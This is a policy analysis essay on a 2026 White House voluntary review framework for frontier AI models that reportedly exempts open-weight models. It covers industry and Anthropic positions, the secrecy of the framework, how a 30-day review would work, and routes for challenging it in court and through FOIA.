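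Once a model's weights are published, a directive would accomplish very little. An "is informed" letter can cover only items that are subject to the export rules, and published weights no longer are. Even if a court let the department proceed, the letter would not work as it did with Anthropic, which held every copy of its model and could switch it off in an evening. Khawam writes that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints, and a developer stops being one when it publishes the weights. The department could still try to keep the developer from exporting unpublished improvements or a successor, which would matter to a company with a better model in training but would not affect the model that had caused the alarm.

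## The August 2026 review framework and its exemption for open weights

When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, its executives complained that the voluntary review framework promised in Executive Order 14409 did not exist yet. The White House showed the framework to a group of companies on August 4 but has not published it. According to people familiar with the briefing, it covers only closed models and exempts those whose weights developers plan to publish.

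### What officials confirmed and what leaked

The White House has confirmed very little about the framework. On August 3 an official said it was "complete by the deadline" of August 1, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that the administration was talking to many companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft.

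The other details of the framework come from unnamed people, several of whom told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies and officials may disagree about which models are state-of-the-art, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), though the review would very probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

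The sources also said the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, limit employees' access to it, and log everyone who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Several news organisations heard about the exemption from their own sources, so it is probably real, but its wording is less certain. Axios' sources said the text states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. That wording would apply only after release, when officials can do the least about a model. It is also unclear whether "closed-source" refers to a model's current state or its developer's plans, which matters because every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes it.

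Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended, but one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

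The White House has given no official reason for keeping the text private. The official who spoke to Axios on August 3 said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Executive Order 14409 classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework.

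Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That seems right, because a developer could learn how long a review takes and who will handle its weights without learning anything about the test questions. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework, so the administration apparently saw some value in publicity.

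### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal to sign

Eleven days before the meeting, technology companies had published their open letter defending open weights. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). About 270 organisations signed, including the hosts Hugging Face and GitHub, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the defence contractor Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend.

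In Microsoft's copy of the letter, the signatories argue that open weights let organisations run cheap, specialised models for everyday work and pay for the most advanced ones only when they need them. They say open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defend distillation as a common and mostly legitimate technique.

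Many signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them, and a startup that builds on free weights saves the cost of training its own model. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, because Axios had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both favoured closer scrutiny of open models. But a company could sign the letter and still support government testing before release, since the letter opposes prohibiting open weights and endorses "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation".

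Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter. Quartz (2026) reports that the company came under pressure for this, and critics accused it of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In Anthropic's statement, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter.

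Amodei was responding partly to reports that officials might stop American businesses from using Chinese open models. He argued that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He worries most about an authoritarian government building more powerful models than the United States has. The most dangerous might be one that China trains in secret for its army, which no rule about published weights would affect. He would rather restrict China's access to advanced chips and crack down on industrial-scale distillation.

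The mandatory testing that Amodei favours would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they would probably be harder on open-weight developers, who could not respond to a failed test by putting the model behind stronger filters. Amodei mentions research into training methods that might make open models safer and so narrow that difference.

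White House adviser David Sacks therefore has some reason to worry that testing rules would entrench the closed-model companies, though Amodei may still be right about the danger. The framework shown to companies a week later did not adopt Amodei's proposal, since it was voluntary and left out open models.

### Why the White House might exempt open weights

The administration has not publicly explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the excitement over Chinese ones. A 30-day wait would put American developers at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors, who could publish whenever they liked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition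 from Chinese AI models".

The framework is a poor tool for restraining Chinese labs because it depends on companies wanting Washington's goodwill, and Moonshot has little reason to care about that. The administration has considered other tools. In 2025 it weighed an order that would have put legal pressure on American companies by letting them host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered relying on persuasion, through an advisory discouraging people from using Chinese models.

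Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could help Chinese open-source companies. Closed American models would face review while their Chinese open-weight rivals would not. But extending the review to American open models would give the Chinese labs another advantage, unless Beijing agreed to something similar.

The fullest argument for the exemption is *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli. He points out that the developer of a closed model controls its safeguards and decides when customers get access, while users of an open-weight model can retrain it, compress it and connect it to other software, creating thousands of versions. A federal test of the original could be obsolete within days, he argues, yet still give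 the model a "misleading government-approved glow". He would encourage developers to publish their own reproducible tests and concentrate official testing on systems that can act, such as a model with passwords and access to live networks.

Nvidia may have influenced the decision. Huang met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the August 4 meeting. Nvidia employees took part in that meeting, where open models came up, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Nobody has reported what Huang asked for. The administration had also favoured open models since its 2025 AI Action Plan, so it might have exempted them without any lobbying.

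### Leaving out the models that nobody can recall

One objection to the exemption is that the review doesn't cover the models that developers can't withdraw after release. Nolan adds that the review also seems to leave out the models that worry US officials most, the open releases from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that review criteria should account for how a developer plans to release a model, including whether it will publish the weights. In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA had already recommended that the government standardise tests and audits and, if appropriate, make them compulsory.

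Oktenli is right that a good test result goes out of date as people modify a model, but a bad result lasts much longer. If government testers find that a model can write working cyberattacks once they train it to stop refusing, that finding still holds when other people release modified versions. Most dangerous versions will also probably be more capable or less cautious than the original, so testing the original gives a rough minimum for what users will be able to do. His argument is therefore a weak reason to skip the test, though it does show that a pass shouldn't be treated as proof of safety.

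### What has happened since August 4

The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. On August 12, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) notes that this would reverse or at least soften what companies had heard a week earlier.

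No later report appears to confirm that the White House made the change. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on September 10. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the questions still unanswered. Officials could have ended the exemption in the meantime without anyone outside the process knowing.

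The effect of the reported change, if adopted, would depend heavily on what counts as frontier-level. The Center for American Progress observes that "frontier" is a moving benchmark, because it means matching or exceeding the most advanced models available. If open models are still months behind the best closed ones, as in the British estimate from July, a test based on matching the current leaders could miss nearly every open model, including one as capable as the closed models that alarmed officials earlier in the year. A fixed threshold would work better, and it should arguably be lower for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

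Federal officials are not publicly known to have asked an American developer to delay or withhold a model's weights. The request to OpenAI in June, which Axios described as the first of its kind, concerned a closed model. Officials may have had no reason to ask, since the leading American companies have mostly kept their most advanced models closed. They may also have asked privately, and the developer may have agreed without disclosing it.

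### What a 30-day review would mean for weights

A review of an open-weight model is useful only before publication, so the developer would have to delay the release and give officials either a private copy or access to one on the developer's servers. Testers would need to examine the model with its refusals trained away and with hacking tools connected to it.

The advice to submit models close to launch suits closed models better than open ones. If testers find a problem in the week before launch, a closed developer can add a filter on its servers. An open-weight developer might have to remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, which could take months. Officials would do better to review an open model twice, once early enough for the developer to change it and again just before publication, though this would add to the developer's costs.

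They would also need to know that the published model is the one they tested. Oktenli suggests that developers publish hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. If the hash of the published weights matches the hash of the tested copy, the two files are the same.

Trusted partners could get early access to an open-weight model only while it stayed on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, an attacker can download them on the same day as a hospital that needs to fix its software. The developer would therefore have to delay publication until the partners had fixed their software.

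If the testers conclude on the thirtieth day that the model is too dangerous to publish, the developer may publish it the next day, because the order creates no license requirement and the framework is voluntary. The finding would still put some pressure on the developer, whose lawyers would worry that victims of a later attack could use the warning against it in court, and whose directors might not want to explain why they had ignored it. If these worries persuade the company to wait, officials have not coerced it, provided that nobody has hinted that its chip license is at risk.

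Some of the other leaked conditions would be awkward for a small open-weight laboratory. Secure storage and detailed access logs cost money, and limits on employees' access could keep the engineers who built the model from finishing it. The protections still serve a purpose, even for a model the laboratory intends to give away a month later, because a leak during the review would make the review pointless if the model turned out to be dangerous.

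### Secret rules, small developers and the courts

People in the industry told Semafor that companies officials have not briefed may stay out of the review because they don't know enough about it. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. A bank choosing between two suppliers might well do so, even if officials had found nothing wrong with the open model because they had never reviewed it.

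More than two dozen groups from the left and right made a similar complaint to Trump on September 9. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories and could entrench the biggest ones. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that officials also will not disclose the reasoning behind review results, so outsiders could learn nothing from them.

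The exemption also spares small developers the cost of a review, which may help some of them catch up with larger rivals. If officials extended the framework to open models, secrecy about the threshold would hurt small developers more than large ones. A startup could spend a year training a model without knowing whether it would cross the threshold, while a larger competitor with staff in Washington could ask officials.

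Secret rules also make it harder to sue. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case in the 1990s could read the export rules and explain why they were too vague. A developer challenging the August framework would have to describe rules it had never seen. If officials pressed the developer to submit an open model, it couldn't quote the exemption to them. A developer that lost customers to "approved" competitors would have trouble establishing standing, because the customers made that choice themselves.

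Secrecy would also weaken a retaliation claim. An official departure from normal procedure can be good evidence of punishment. Suppose a developer criticises the administration, and officials then take the full 30 days over its model and keep it with trusted partners for another two months. Without access to the framework or any record of how long other reviews took, the developer can't show that this was unusual.

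The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open-weight one. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to put oversight under civilian control, said the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would help developers only if its powers also covered informal requests.

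The Freedom of Information Act may be a quicker way to get the text. It lets anyone request federal agencies' records and sue if an agency refuses. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the framework in August, arguing that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Gold. Someone who sues for records has to show only that the government withheld the requested records, not that the framework harmed them. The government can keep properly classified material secret, but the White House official's remark in August makes it harder to argue that the whole framework is classified.
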